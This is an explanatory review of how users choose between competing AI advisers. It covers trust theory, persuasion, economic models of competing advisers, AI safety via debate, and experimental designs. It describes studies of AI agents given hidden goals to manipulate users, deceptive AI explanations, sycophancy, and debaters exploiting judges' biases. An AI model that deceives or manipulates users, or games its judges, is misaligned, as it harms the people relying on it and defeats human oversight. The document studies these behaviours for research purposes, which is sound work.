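# Whether trustworthiness or persuasiveness drives user reliance on competing AI advisers

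## What it means to rely on an AI adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends an answer or action to a user, who makes the final decision. People consult AI advisers about health, money and the law, often on questions they can't answer themselves, and they can easily consult more than one. Suppose a man who takes daily blood-pressure tablets hurts his back and asks two chatbots whether he can safely take a common painkiller as well. One recommends it for a few days, and the other warns against it. Both answer clearly, describe what the drugs do in the kidneys, and cite a clinical guideline. He has never studied pharmacology and can't tell a good guideline from a bad one. He still has to decide whether to take the painkiller, and either choice means going against one chatbot's advice.

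A user choosing between competing AI advisers might go by their honesty and competence, as far as the user can judge them, by their explanations, or simply by which one is more persuasive. If persuasiveness decides the choice, an honest system that expresses uncertainty when the evidence is uncertain could lose users to a rival that never does. A company competing for users would then gain more by improving how its system presents answers than by correcting the system's errors.

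Plato raised this difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how lay people should choose between rival experts, takes up the same problem. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people can sell it at a high price, as the sophists once did and as expert witnesses do in adversarial courts. The market for chatbots may also turn out to reward demeanour in this way.

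### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A user relies on an adviser when he acts on its recommendation, which an observer can record without asking him anything. Trust is an attitude, the user's willingness to depend on the adviser in the expectation that it will serve him well. Much research on AI borrows the idea from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 paper on people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the second. Vulnerability means having something to lose, and it distinguishes trust from mere predictability. Employees may know that their boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, but they don't trust him with it. A chatbot that always recommended its owner's products would likewise be predictable without giving users a reason to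 trust it.

Trust and reliance usually go together, but either can occur alone. A man in pain may take a painkiller recommended by a chatbot he barely trusts, because the pharmacy is shut. Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, make this point about people who lack a viable alternative. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe the reverse case, in which a user trusts the AI but does the task himself because he considers it too risky to delegate.

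Some researchers use "trust" to mean reliance. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust in AI" for reliance under uncertainty and limited control. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) calls reliance "behavioural trust" and distinguishes it from the trust that users report in questionnaires. This distinction matters when reading any experiment, because a user can rate an adviser highly on a questionnaire without following its advice.

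Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the adviser. Mayer and colleagues divide it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability, or competence, is specific to a domain, so a system that writes excellent code may be unreliable on drug interactions. Benevolence means good intentions towards the user, apart from any wish to profit from them. Integrity means following principles that the user finds acceptable. For an adviser, the most important of these is honesty, which includes not hiding uncertainty.

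Whether a chatbot can have intentions is debatable. Singh and Mayer avoid this question by judging the technology together with the organisation that runs it, so a chatbot's benevolence depends on whether its owner built and deployed it with users' interests in mind. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) similarly adapts the three parts to cover how well the system performs, why its makers developed it and how it operates.

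An adviser can be strong in one aspect of trustworthiness and weak in another. Singh and Mayer imagine a bank whose AI favours married mortgage applicants. A married couple who think this is unfair to single people would find the system benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity. A well-meant medical chatbot can be incompetent because its makers trained it on outdated guidelines. A knowledgeable one can be dishonest, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. So when two advisers disagree, neither is necessarily more trustworthy overall. One may be more knowledgeable while the other is franker about the limits of its knowledge, and which one the user should follow may depend on the question.

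### What the user can observe

Users cannot observe any of these qualities directly. Schlicker and colleagues compare judging an AI system to judging a stranger's personality, where we infer extraversion from cues such as colourful clothes and a lot of talking. They propose that how closely a system's perceived trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness depends on four conditions: relevant cues must exist and be available to the user, who must notice them and weigh them correctly. The man's two chatbots might have very different error rates on drug questions, but he could not use this highly relevant cue if neither company published the rates. He can always see how the chatbots write.

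The signals available to a user include an adviser's track record, its apparent confidence, its fluency, the reasons and sources it gives, and its reputation, but some of these are more informative than others.

Goldman thinks the track record may be the best evidence a novice can have. Someone who cannot judge an expert's answer today can often judge it later. In 2000, an ordinary resident of Santa Fe could only guess whether the city would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must have some special knowledge, and the novice can recognise this without acquiring the knowledge himself. However, users have to learn how things turned out. Even then, if the man takes the painkiller and feels fine, he does not know whether the advice was sound or he was lucky.

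An adviser supplies its reasons on the spot, but most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot establish whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. The novice can sometimes judge how the experts perform in debate, however. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and gets no rebuttal in return, a listener who cannot assess any of her rebuttals can still infer that she probably knows more. Goldman considers this inference delicate, because quick and smooth replies can come from coaching as well as from knowledge. It is more delicate still for chatbots, because a language model produces such replies whether or not they are correct. Fluency and confident wording therefore do little to separate a good adviser from a bad one.

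The man might ask a third chatbot to break the tie. Goldman shows with a short calculation when such agreement is worth anything. Let H be the disputed answer, and suppose that advisers X and Y both give it. The weight of this evidence is the probability of their agreeing on H if H is true, divided by the probability of their agreeing on H if H is false. That ratio is the product of two others:

P(X gives H | H true) / P(X gives H | H false) × P(Y gives H | X gives H, H true) / P(Y gives H | X gives H, H false)

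The left-hand ratio is the evidence from X alone. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the right-hand ratio equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, whether Y agrees every time or only eight times in ten. This may be partly true of chatbots that learned from much the same text, so the same answer from three of them could provide little more evidence than an answer from one.

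Interests are easier to look into. A user can often find out who owns a chatbot and what else the owner sells. If only one of two competing owners has a reason to mislead him, the user can fairly prefer the other's chatbot.

### Persuasion by reasons and by surface cues

Persuasiveness is an adviser's power to move users towards the answer it argues for, whether or not that answer is right. In psychology, *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines persuasion just as neutrally, as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication.

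Petty and Cacioppo describe two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person thinks through the arguments and changes his mind on their merits. On the peripheral or surface route, he is swayed by a simple cue, such as an attractive source or the number of arguments, without examining the arguments themselves. These are the ends of a scale. Faced with a treasury secretary's plan for a tax rise, one citizen goes to the library and reworks his own taxes under the new rules, while another accepts the plan because he finds the secretary credible. Where a person falls on the scale depends on motivation and ability. The man with the bad back is highly motivated but lacks the knowledge to assess the arguments, and Petty and Cacioppo hold that even a highly motivated person in this position may have to rely on simple cues.

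*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) applies the two routes to the explanations that language models write. It separates an explanation's mode of reasoning, type of evidence, style of communication and visual format, any of which an attacker could change without changing the recommendation. Tone and apparent confidence can act as surface cues. A citation can persuade the man by either route, through its content if he reads the relevant page of the guideline, or as a surface cue if he only notices that it is there.

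Persuasiveness is compatible with trustworthiness, since a competent and honest adviser that explains good reasons clearly will persuade people, and should. Surface cues can also be good guides. The man may do better to rely on an adviser's well-earned reputation than on his own amateur reading of the evidence about kidneys. Careful thought does not protect him from an adviser that has selected its arguments to suit its conclusion. Persuasiveness and trustworthiness conflict when the things that persuade users don't track what is true, and Liao and Sundar warn that someone who manipulates a system's cues can win trust that the underlying model does not deserve. Appearing trustworthy is an old technique of persuasion. Mayer and colleagues observe that their three factors parallel the intelligence, character and goodwill on which, according to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a speaker's standing with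 an audience depends.

The man might choose between his two chatbots in several ways. If users follow the better record, he will side with the chatbot that has served him well before, however plainly it writes. If they follow the better argument, he will side with the one whose case holds up as far as he can check it, and the outcome will depend heavily on whether true answers come with better arguments than false ones. If they respond to manner, he will choose the warmer or more assured chatbot even if its record is worse. Users may also favour an adviser simply because it explains itself, almost regardless of what the explanation contains. On personal and moral questions, which may have no single correct answer, they may be influenced by how closely an adviser's decisions and values match their own. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose among AI advisers that differ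 in these two kinds of match.

### When following advice is the right thing to do

Suppose that only one chatbot advises the man and that the two drugs are in fact dangerous together. If the chatbot warns him and he takes the painkiller anyway, he has rejected correct advice, which is underreliance. If it recommends the painkiller and he takes it, he has followed wrong advice, which is overreliance. Appropriate reliance would mean heeding the warning but refusing the recommendation, which requires him to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well without showing that ability.

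*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that the outcome standard judges users by something they could not have known. It proposes a second standard that judges their strategy, based on whether they deferred to the AI system when they could expect it to do better than they would. Someone who follows an excellent adviser on the one occasion it errs has overrelied by the outcome standard but behaved sensibly by the strategy standard. The objection is a good one when assigning blame, but the outcome standard remains useful for measuring harm, since wrong advice does damage even when it was reasonable to follow. Over many questions, a sensible strategy should also lead to better outcomes.

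Many experiments on reliance use a design that psychologists first developed to study advice between people, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers applied it to AI. A participant, called the judge, answers a question alone, such as how far apart two cities are or which of two diagnoses fits a case. The judge then sees the adviser's answer and gives a final one, which researchers compare with the first. If judge and adviser agree from the start, the final answer reveals nothing about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, because the judge may have ignored the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one. When the two differ on a question with only two possible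 answers, one of them must be right. A judge who started out right overrelies by switching to the AI's answer, and one who started out wrong underrelies by not switching.

Some experimenters show the advice at once, without first asking participants for their own answer, which Spillner and colleagues call a one-step set-up. This is probably closer to everyday use, since few people write down a guess before they ask a chatbot, but experimenters cannot tell whether the advice changed anyone's mind. In the two-step set-up, committing to an answer first may make people think harder. Some researchers recommend the extra step for that reason, but it may also change the reliance that the experimenter wants to measure.

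A judge with a single adviser can only accept or refuse the advice. When two advisers disagree, the judge has to choose between them, and an experimenter who varies the advisers' accuracy separately from their manner can find out whether accuracy or manner sways the judge.

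## Theory: when competition between advisers favours the honest one

Lawyers defend adversarial trials by saying that the truth comes out when rival parties argue their cases, and people have long defended a free press the same way. Economists have worked out when this holds for a listener whose informants all want something from him. He needs some reason to heed them at all. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists five: a message may be easier to send for someone with good news, speaker and listener may share interests, the listener may be able to verify the message, the speaker may have a reputation to protect, or the speaker may have committed in advance to a way of reporting. Models of competing advisers mostly rely on verification or commitment.

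### Facts that the user can check

If advisers can withhold facts but cannot lie, even a seller with no competitors may reveal nearly everything. Economists call this process unravelling, and Gurney (2017) summarises it in *Filling in the Blanks*. The seller of an excellent product discloses its quality. Buyers infer that a silent seller has something worse to offer, so the seller of a good product does better to disclose too, and so on until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing.

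This works only if buyers treat silence as bad news. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) finds that competition may be unnecessary when the listener is strategically sophisticated and knows both which facts matter and what the adviser wants. The man with the bad back doesn't meet these conditions, because he doesn't know which facts about his kidneys a chatbot could have mentioned and so can't notice that it left one out.

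Competition is not generally enough for a listener like him either, but Milgrom and Roberts show that it can make up for his lack of knowledge if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose one chatbot belongs to the maker of the painkiller and the other to the maker of a rival treatment. He would take the painkiller based on the facts he has heard so far, but the full facts count against it. The rival company would gain if he decided against it, so it discloses the missing fact. If he were about to refuse a painkiller that was safe, its maker would disclose that instead. One company or the other has a reason to add something until he is about to make the decision that the full facts support. He does not need to know their motives, as long as he understands each fact when he sees it and changes his mind accordingly.

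That last condition is hard to meet. A chatbot can misdescribe a guideline or cite one that does not exist, and the man may be unable to check a fact that a pharmacist could check in a minute. It also matters that the companies want opposite things, and the owners of two general-purpose chatbots probably have no stake in whether he takes a painkiller, so neither gains much by correcting the other. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) studies markets where some customers do not suspect low quality when a seller says nothing about it. Neither competition nor shrewder customers necessarily protect them. In the model, firms exploit these naive customers when products differ in quality, high quality is more likely than low, and many other customers are shrewd. Campaigns to educate consumers can therefore encourage exploitation.

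### One adviser who chooses the evidence

An adviser can also steer a listener without lying or hiding anything, by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but the law requires him to report every result.

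With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since innocence is more likely. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. Anyone it points to is guilty with a probability of one half, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to obtain convictions.

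The judge gains nothing from this evidence. She decides 70 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, but she would have got the same number right by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence. She avoids doing worse only because she knows how the prosecutor chose his evidence and allows for it using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If she took every report of guilt as proof, he could run an investigation that always pointed to guilt, and she would decide only 30 cases correctly. A chatbot user in the judge's position would need to know how the company had trained its system to select evidence.

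*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) shows how much a user can gain from one misaligned adviser of this kind. The user answers n yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI knows the answers and wants her to say yes as often as possible. Let R₀ be the number she would expect to get right unaided. If the AI uses the strategy that is best for itself, she gets at most (n + R₀)/2 right, so its advice closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. She can always get half the answers right unaided, so the advice can multiply her score by at most 3/2.

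Often she gains much less. If the answers are statistically independent, she gains nothing, just as the judge gained nothing on her single question. Correlation helps her because a recommendation on one question then carries information about the others, so the AI can't slant each answer separately. In Yachbes and Tardos's example with six correlated questions, her score rises by a factor of 39/31, or about 26%. All of this assumes the user knows the AI's strategy and reasons perfectly about it.

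### A second adviser on the other side

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) adds a defence lawyer to a courtroom model with a prosecutor and a judge. The defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, and if he alone could investigate, he wouldn't, because the judge acquits by default. When both lawyers can investigate, the judge learns whether each defendant is guilty.

To see why, suppose that after seeing all the evidence she thinks a defendant is 40% likely to be guilty, and so is going to acquit. The prosecutor can order one more test, which will either raise that figure to 50% or lower it to zero. He gains if it rises and loses nothing if it falls. If she instead thinks the defendant is 60% likely to be guilty, and so is going to convict, the defence lawyer has the same reason to order another test, so the two sides stop ordering tests only when she is certain.

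The argument relies on the fact that either lawyer can add to what the judge learns, but neither can take away what the other has shown her. Gentzkow and Kamenica derive from this that adding advisers, or making their interests less aligned, never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative. They acknowledge that the listener must process everything she receives correctly and without effort, so that one adviser's useless messages can't keep her from taking in what another has told her. A man reading two long answers about kidneys on his phone can't do this, and a language model can easily make its answer longer.

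Competition also does little to expose information that both advisers want to hide. Gentzkow and Kamenica vary the trial so that the defendant is a confessed terrorist and the only question is whether interrogators tortured him. Both lawyers now want to keep terrorist organisations from learning about interrogation methods. If this shared concern is moderately strong, the trial can end with the judge only 75% sure that the confession was legal, because neither lawyer wants to reveal more.

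Their example from advertising is closer to the market for chatbots. Two firms sell rival products, and a consumer may buy either or neither. Both products may be good, both may be bad, or only the second may be good. Competition ensures that she learns whether the second product is better. If neither is better, she may not learn whether both are good or both are bad, because both firms want her to think they are good. Chatbot companies have a similar reason to expose errors that only a rival's system makes, and to keep quiet about errors that all their systems make.

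A second adviser can even do harm. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two advisers with identical interests both tell the listener about a minor matter, and after that neither can gain by telling her about the important one. A single adviser would have told her about the important matter, and everyone would have been better off.

### Many advisers with different biases

Real AI companies have interests that partly overlap and partly conflict, both with one another's and with the user's. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) allows for any such mixture. In its model, a user chooses an action a, and her utility u(a, y), on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on both a and a state of the world y that she can't observe. She has some information of her own, and the AI advisers have further information about y. Each adviser i has a utility Uᵢ(a, y), which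 also depends on what she does.

Each company first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its system responds to anything the user says. Releasing a model with fixed weights is one such commitment. The user learns the rules and decides how to question the systems. She then talks to each one privately, works out how likely each possible state is, and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

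None of the advisers has to be well-meaning. Collina and colleagues assume only that their biases roughly cancel. Formally, there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

The assumption is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities matches the user's utility to within ε, apart from a constant. This means the user's utility lies in or near the convex hull of the advisers' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical systems, each backed by a drug company. Each system's utility is higher for better treatments, but also for its own company's drugs. Because an extra sale for one company is a lost sale for another, the favouritism cancels out in the average and leaves the doctor's own aim.

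Collina and colleagues compare the user's result with what she would get from a perfectly aligned adviser, one whose utility is the same as hers. They prove that she falls short of this benchmark by at most 2ε in every Nash equilibrium, meaning any situation in which no company can gain by changing its rule alone. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any equilibrium, and let one company switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user could now ignore all the other systems, so she does at least as well as the benchmark.
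2. The company can't have gained by switching, or the starting point would not have been an equilibrium. The same is true of every other company, so the weighted average of their gains is zero or less.
3. That average matches the user's utility to within ε before the switch and to within ε after it. Her own gain is therefore at most 2ε, and she must have been within 2ε of the benchmark already.

The averaging works only if the user acts the same way whichever company switches. She does if she would learn the best action under the aligned rule, because she then takes that action no matter which company she learned it from. This step of the proof would fail for a user who heeded a warning from one brand but dismissed the identical warning from another.

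The same paper illustrates the effect of competition with another trial. This time two-thirds of the defendants are guilty, and the lawyers care somewhat about justice as well as winning.

| Payoff to | Convict guilty | Acquit guilty | Convict innocent | Acquit innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Defence lawyer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Judge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The judge's payoff is the sum of the lawyers' payoffs in every column, so the biases cancel exactly and ε is zero. Suppose, though, that each lawyer plans his case as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor offers no evidence, since the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer offers evidence that points to innocence for all the innocent and for half of the guilty. A defendant with such evidence is as likely to be innocent as guilty, and the judge, who breaks ties in favour of acquittal, lets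 him go. Her expected payoff is

2/3 × (1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1) + 1/3 × 2 = 5/3

She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer.

Once the prosecutor takes account of his rival, he does better by revealing the truth in every case. His expected payoff rises from 2/3 to 4/3, because the judge then convicts all of the guilty instead of half. The defence lawyer's payoff drops from 1 to 2/3, and the judge's rises to 2, the highest she can get. Since ε is zero, the theorem guarantees her this payoff in any equilibrium. A user who puts the same question to two chatbots may be closer to the earlier situation, in which the prosecutor ignored his rival, if the chatbots' makers did not design them with each other in mind.

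Biases that all the advisers share do not cancel out. Suppose every company's medical system adds 0.2 to the value of prescribing any drug. Every weighted average then includes that 0.2. The constant c can absorb half of it, which leaves ε at 0.1, so under the theorem the doctor can still lose up to 0.2, as much as the bias itself. A preference for keeping users chatting longer would be a shared bias of this kind.

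Collina and colleagues tested the assumption on language models. They reworded one prompt 100 times and used each version to collect film ratings, then did the same with 1,000 moral scenarios. They compared the film ratings with average human ratings and the moral ratings with those from the original prompt. The best weighted average had about 71% less squared error than the best single version on films, and 52% less on the moral scenarios. An unweighted average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version. But rewording a prompt mostly produces scattered errors, which cancel out more easily than biases from commercial interests that all companies share.

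The theorem assumes that the user knows every system's rule and draws exactly the right conclusions from what each system tells her. Collina and colleagues relax this assumption in one version by letting her choose partly at random. She picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is the utility she expects from it and λ measures how sharply she discriminates between actions. With λ at 20 and two actions, she picks one that looks better by 0.1 about 88% of the time, and her randomness lowers her expected utility by at most 0.035. The guarantee in this version also includes an allowance for what she fails to learn in conversation. With the same λ, two actions and a 10% chance that user and adviser fail to reach agreement, this allowance becomes smaller than the whole utility scale only after more than 10²⁰ rounds of conversation. Real conversations may well converge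 faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

The randomness of this user's mistakes matters more for chatbots. Her beliefs are still correct given what she has heard, and confident wording does not change them. A user swayed by confidence instead errs in whichever direction the more confident adviser prefers.

In another version, the user tries all the systems and then uses only the one that gives her the highest expected utility. The 2ε guarantee holds here without the condition that she acts the same way whichever company switches. This version most resembles choosing a chatbot, but it requires her to choose by results. If she chose the system that seemed most convincing, she might not choose a company that switched to the aligned rule, and the first step of the proof would fail.

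### Debate and the difficulty of refuting a lie

The companies in Collina and colleagues' model care about what the user does, whether or not she picks their system, whereas advisers in a debate care only about winning. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems answer a question and take turns making statements, and a human judge then decides which wins. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a liar loses to a competent opponent, and in equilibrium both systems tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

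The judge does not have to master the subject. Suppose one chatbot tells the man that a guideline permits the painkiller, and the other replies that the guideline makes an exception for his type of tablet and quotes the sentence. He only has to check whether the guideline contains that sentence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as zooming in on an easily verified claim in this way. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that if lies are easier to refute than truths, the best debaters never lie under this rule.

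Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time can confirm one adviser's answer if it has a short proof. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger than the class of problems whose answers have short proofs. The possible arguments form an enormous tree, but she has to follow only the one branch that the debaters choose.

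Unlike perfect debaters, real ones do not know the whole tree. An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in a long argument for it. If the argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks a step at random finds the error one time in 100. The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest one can say the same about a long argument that is sound. Researchers call long arguments with such hard-to-find mistakes obfuscated arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* points out that they undermine the original proposal's inference that a claim is true if nobody refuted it. In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI aimed to get correct answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts themselves (*Writeup*), and obfuscated arguments are a serious problem for that aim.

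*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses part of this objection. The original theory let the honest debater use a number of computing steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, which soon becomes impossible. In the new debate designs, the honest side can always win with a number of steps that grows only polynomially, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. These designs still don't handle every argument whose flaw is hard to locate. In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate, which targets obfuscation directly.

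Systematic errors by judges pose a different problem because, unlike random errors, they don't average out. If each of 101 judges is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a debater finds a style of answer that makes each judge wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Training debaters to win rewards them for finding such a style. Defenders of debate can answer that the honest system is free to expose the trick and that judges can learn to watch for it. This is enough only if exposing a misleading style is easier than winning with one, and only experiments with human judges can establish whether it is.

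## How an experiment can separate honesty from persuasiveness

If a man with a bad back heeds a chatbot's warning, his choice alone doesn't show whether he was responding to its honesty, knowledge, reasons or skill at arguing, because these qualities often vary together in commercial products. An experimenter can build advisers in which they vary separately.

Experiments usually separate honesty from persuasiveness with a factorial design, which tests every combination of the qualities under study. Varying honesty, competence, explanation and persuasiveness at two levels each gives 16 kinds of adviser. Participants see two advisers disagree and choose between them. The most important contest is between an honest adviser and a more persuasive dishonest one. To interpret the result, the experimenter also needs a contest between two honest advisers who differ in persuasiveness, and one between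 an honest and a dishonest adviser who are equally persuasive. Sixteen advisers make 120 possible pairs, so in practice the experimenter can test only a few.

### Building the advisers

Competence is the easiest quality to vary. The experimenter assigns a language model an answer to each question and prompts it to argue for that answer, which fixes the model's accuracy in advance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* to make assistants that were right on all, half or none of their early questions.

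Honesty is harder to isolate because a false statement can be a lie or a mistake. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls a system dishonest only when it states what it takes to be false, and incompetent when it takes its false statement to be true. Researchers can't always tell what a model takes to be true, but they can control the information it receives. They could show one copy of a model the correct answer and instruct it to argue for the wrong one, then have a second copy report from a reference work doctored to support the same wrong answer. Both copies would recommend that answer, the first dishonestly and the second by mistake.

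An adviser can also be dishonest about its purpose. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, assigned 233 participants to one of three AI agents. The first served the user's interests, the second secretly aimed to steer users towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave a model a covert goal and told it either to use specific manipulative techniques or not to invent misinformation or deceive. A model that followed the second instruction would hide its goal without lying about the subject. Users might react differently to that than to lies, so it matters which kind of dishonesty an experiment tests.

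In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used two methods to vary how persuasive AI models were when arguing about politics with British adults. They prompted the models to follow one of eight strategies, and they trained another model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change the user's mind most. Prompting the models to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that limiting how much an AI could say lowered its persuasiveness to human levels.

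An experiment can vary whether the AI gives an explanation. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had participants rate 20 statements, then showed some participants only the AI's verdict of true or false, and others the verdict with a reason. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* varied the recommendation and the reasons independently. For each everyday dilemma, the researchers paired each of two possible decisions with each of two values that could justify either decision, giving four replies.

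### Checking that the advisers differ as intended

A prompt meant to make an adviser more persuasive can also make it less truthful. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They discovered this only because they had an AI fact-checker rate 466,769 claims and compared a subset of its ratings with those of professionals. A prompt can also reduce accuracy without significantly increasing persuasiveness, as happened when another model was told to use fabricated information.

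Some checks concern the text alone. Danry and colleagues each independently verified whether the explanations were true and logically valid, and they found no significant difference between honest and deceptive ones in length, sentiment, subjectivity or reading level. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested its replies on 42 annotators who did not know what each reply was supposed to convey, and required them to identify the intended recommendation and the intended value at least 85% of the time.

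Text that looks persuasive may still fail to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in their model's messages and found that more cues did not consistently lead to more success. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, adding psychological tactics to an agent that already had a hidden aim made almost no difference. On emotional problems, such as conflicts with other people, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the agent had only the hidden aim, 41.5% when it also had the tactics, and 12.8% when it was neutral. An experiment that used those two manipulative agents as its less and more persuasive advisers would have barely varied persuasiveness. It is safer to measure persuasiveness beforehand on people outside the main experiment, by having each adviser argue alone for the same set of true and false answers and comparing the results with a control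 group that hears no argument.

Participants' impressions are a poor check on honesty. On the emotional problems, 86.4% of those who used the agent with only a hidden aim found it helpful, compared with 87.1% of those who used the neutral agent.

### What following the wrong adviser costs

Suppose a user answers 100 two-option questions. The honest adviser is right on 80 and its rival on 60, and their errors are independent.

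| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser right | 48 | 32 |
| Honest adviser wrong | 12 | 8 |

The advisers agree on 56 questions, and a user who accepts their shared answers gets 48 of these right. The rest of her score depends on the 44 disagreements. If she follows the rival on a share q of them, regardless of which adviser is right, she can expect to score

48 + 32(1 − q) + 12q = 80 − 20q

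She scores 80 if she always follows the honest adviser. If she finds the rival more persuasive and follows it 70% of the time, she scores 66, which is less than the 70 she would get by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed. A perfect judge of arguments would score 92, missing only the eight questions both advisers get wrong.

A user who judges the arguments does better than one who always follows the honest adviser only if she is right on more than 32 of the 44 disagreements, or about 73%. A user who is right on 70% of them is clearly learning something from the arguments, but she scores about 79 and would do slightly better by always following the honest adviser, if she knew which one that was. The possible gain from judging also depends on which questions each adviser gets wrong. If the rival were right only on questions that the honest adviser also got right, they would disagree on 20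 questions, the honest adviser would be right on all 20, and even a perfect judge would score no more than 80.

The experimenter has to record the share of questions on which a user follows the rival separately for those where it is right and those where it is wrong, because the overall share doesn't show whether she is responding to the truth. For example, Anna and Beth might each follow the rival on 17 of the 44 disagreements. Anna pays no attention to who is right and can expect to score about 72. Beth follows the rival on 9 of the 12 questions where it is right and 8 of the 32 where it is wrong, and she scores 81. If a user follows the rival on the same share of questions in both cases, the truth of an answer is making no difference to her choice.

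### Measures of reliance

With a single adviser, the simplest measure of reliance is the switching rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements on which a user switches to the system's answer. Suppose a user disagrees with the adviser on 40 two-option questions, and the adviser is right on 30 of them. If she switches on exactly those 30, her switching rate is 75% and her reliance is perfect. If she switches on 24 of the 30 and on 6 of the other 10, her switching rate is still 75%, but she has rejected 20% of the correct advice (her rate of underreliance) and followed 60% of the wrong advice (her rate of overreliance).

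Studies differ in how they count overreliance. About ten of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a definition that includes cases where the user had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI. This can give a higher rate than counting only cases where the user initially disagreed with the AI.

Confidence change measures persuasion even when the user does not switch answers. The scale runs from −100 (certain that the adviser is wrong) to +100 (certain that it is right). If the man is 60% confident that the painkiller is safe, he starts at −60 with respect to the chatbot that warns him. If he ends up only 20% confident that it is safe, he has moved 40 points towards the warning without changing his answer. Jones and colleagues halve such figures so that the largest possible change is 100.

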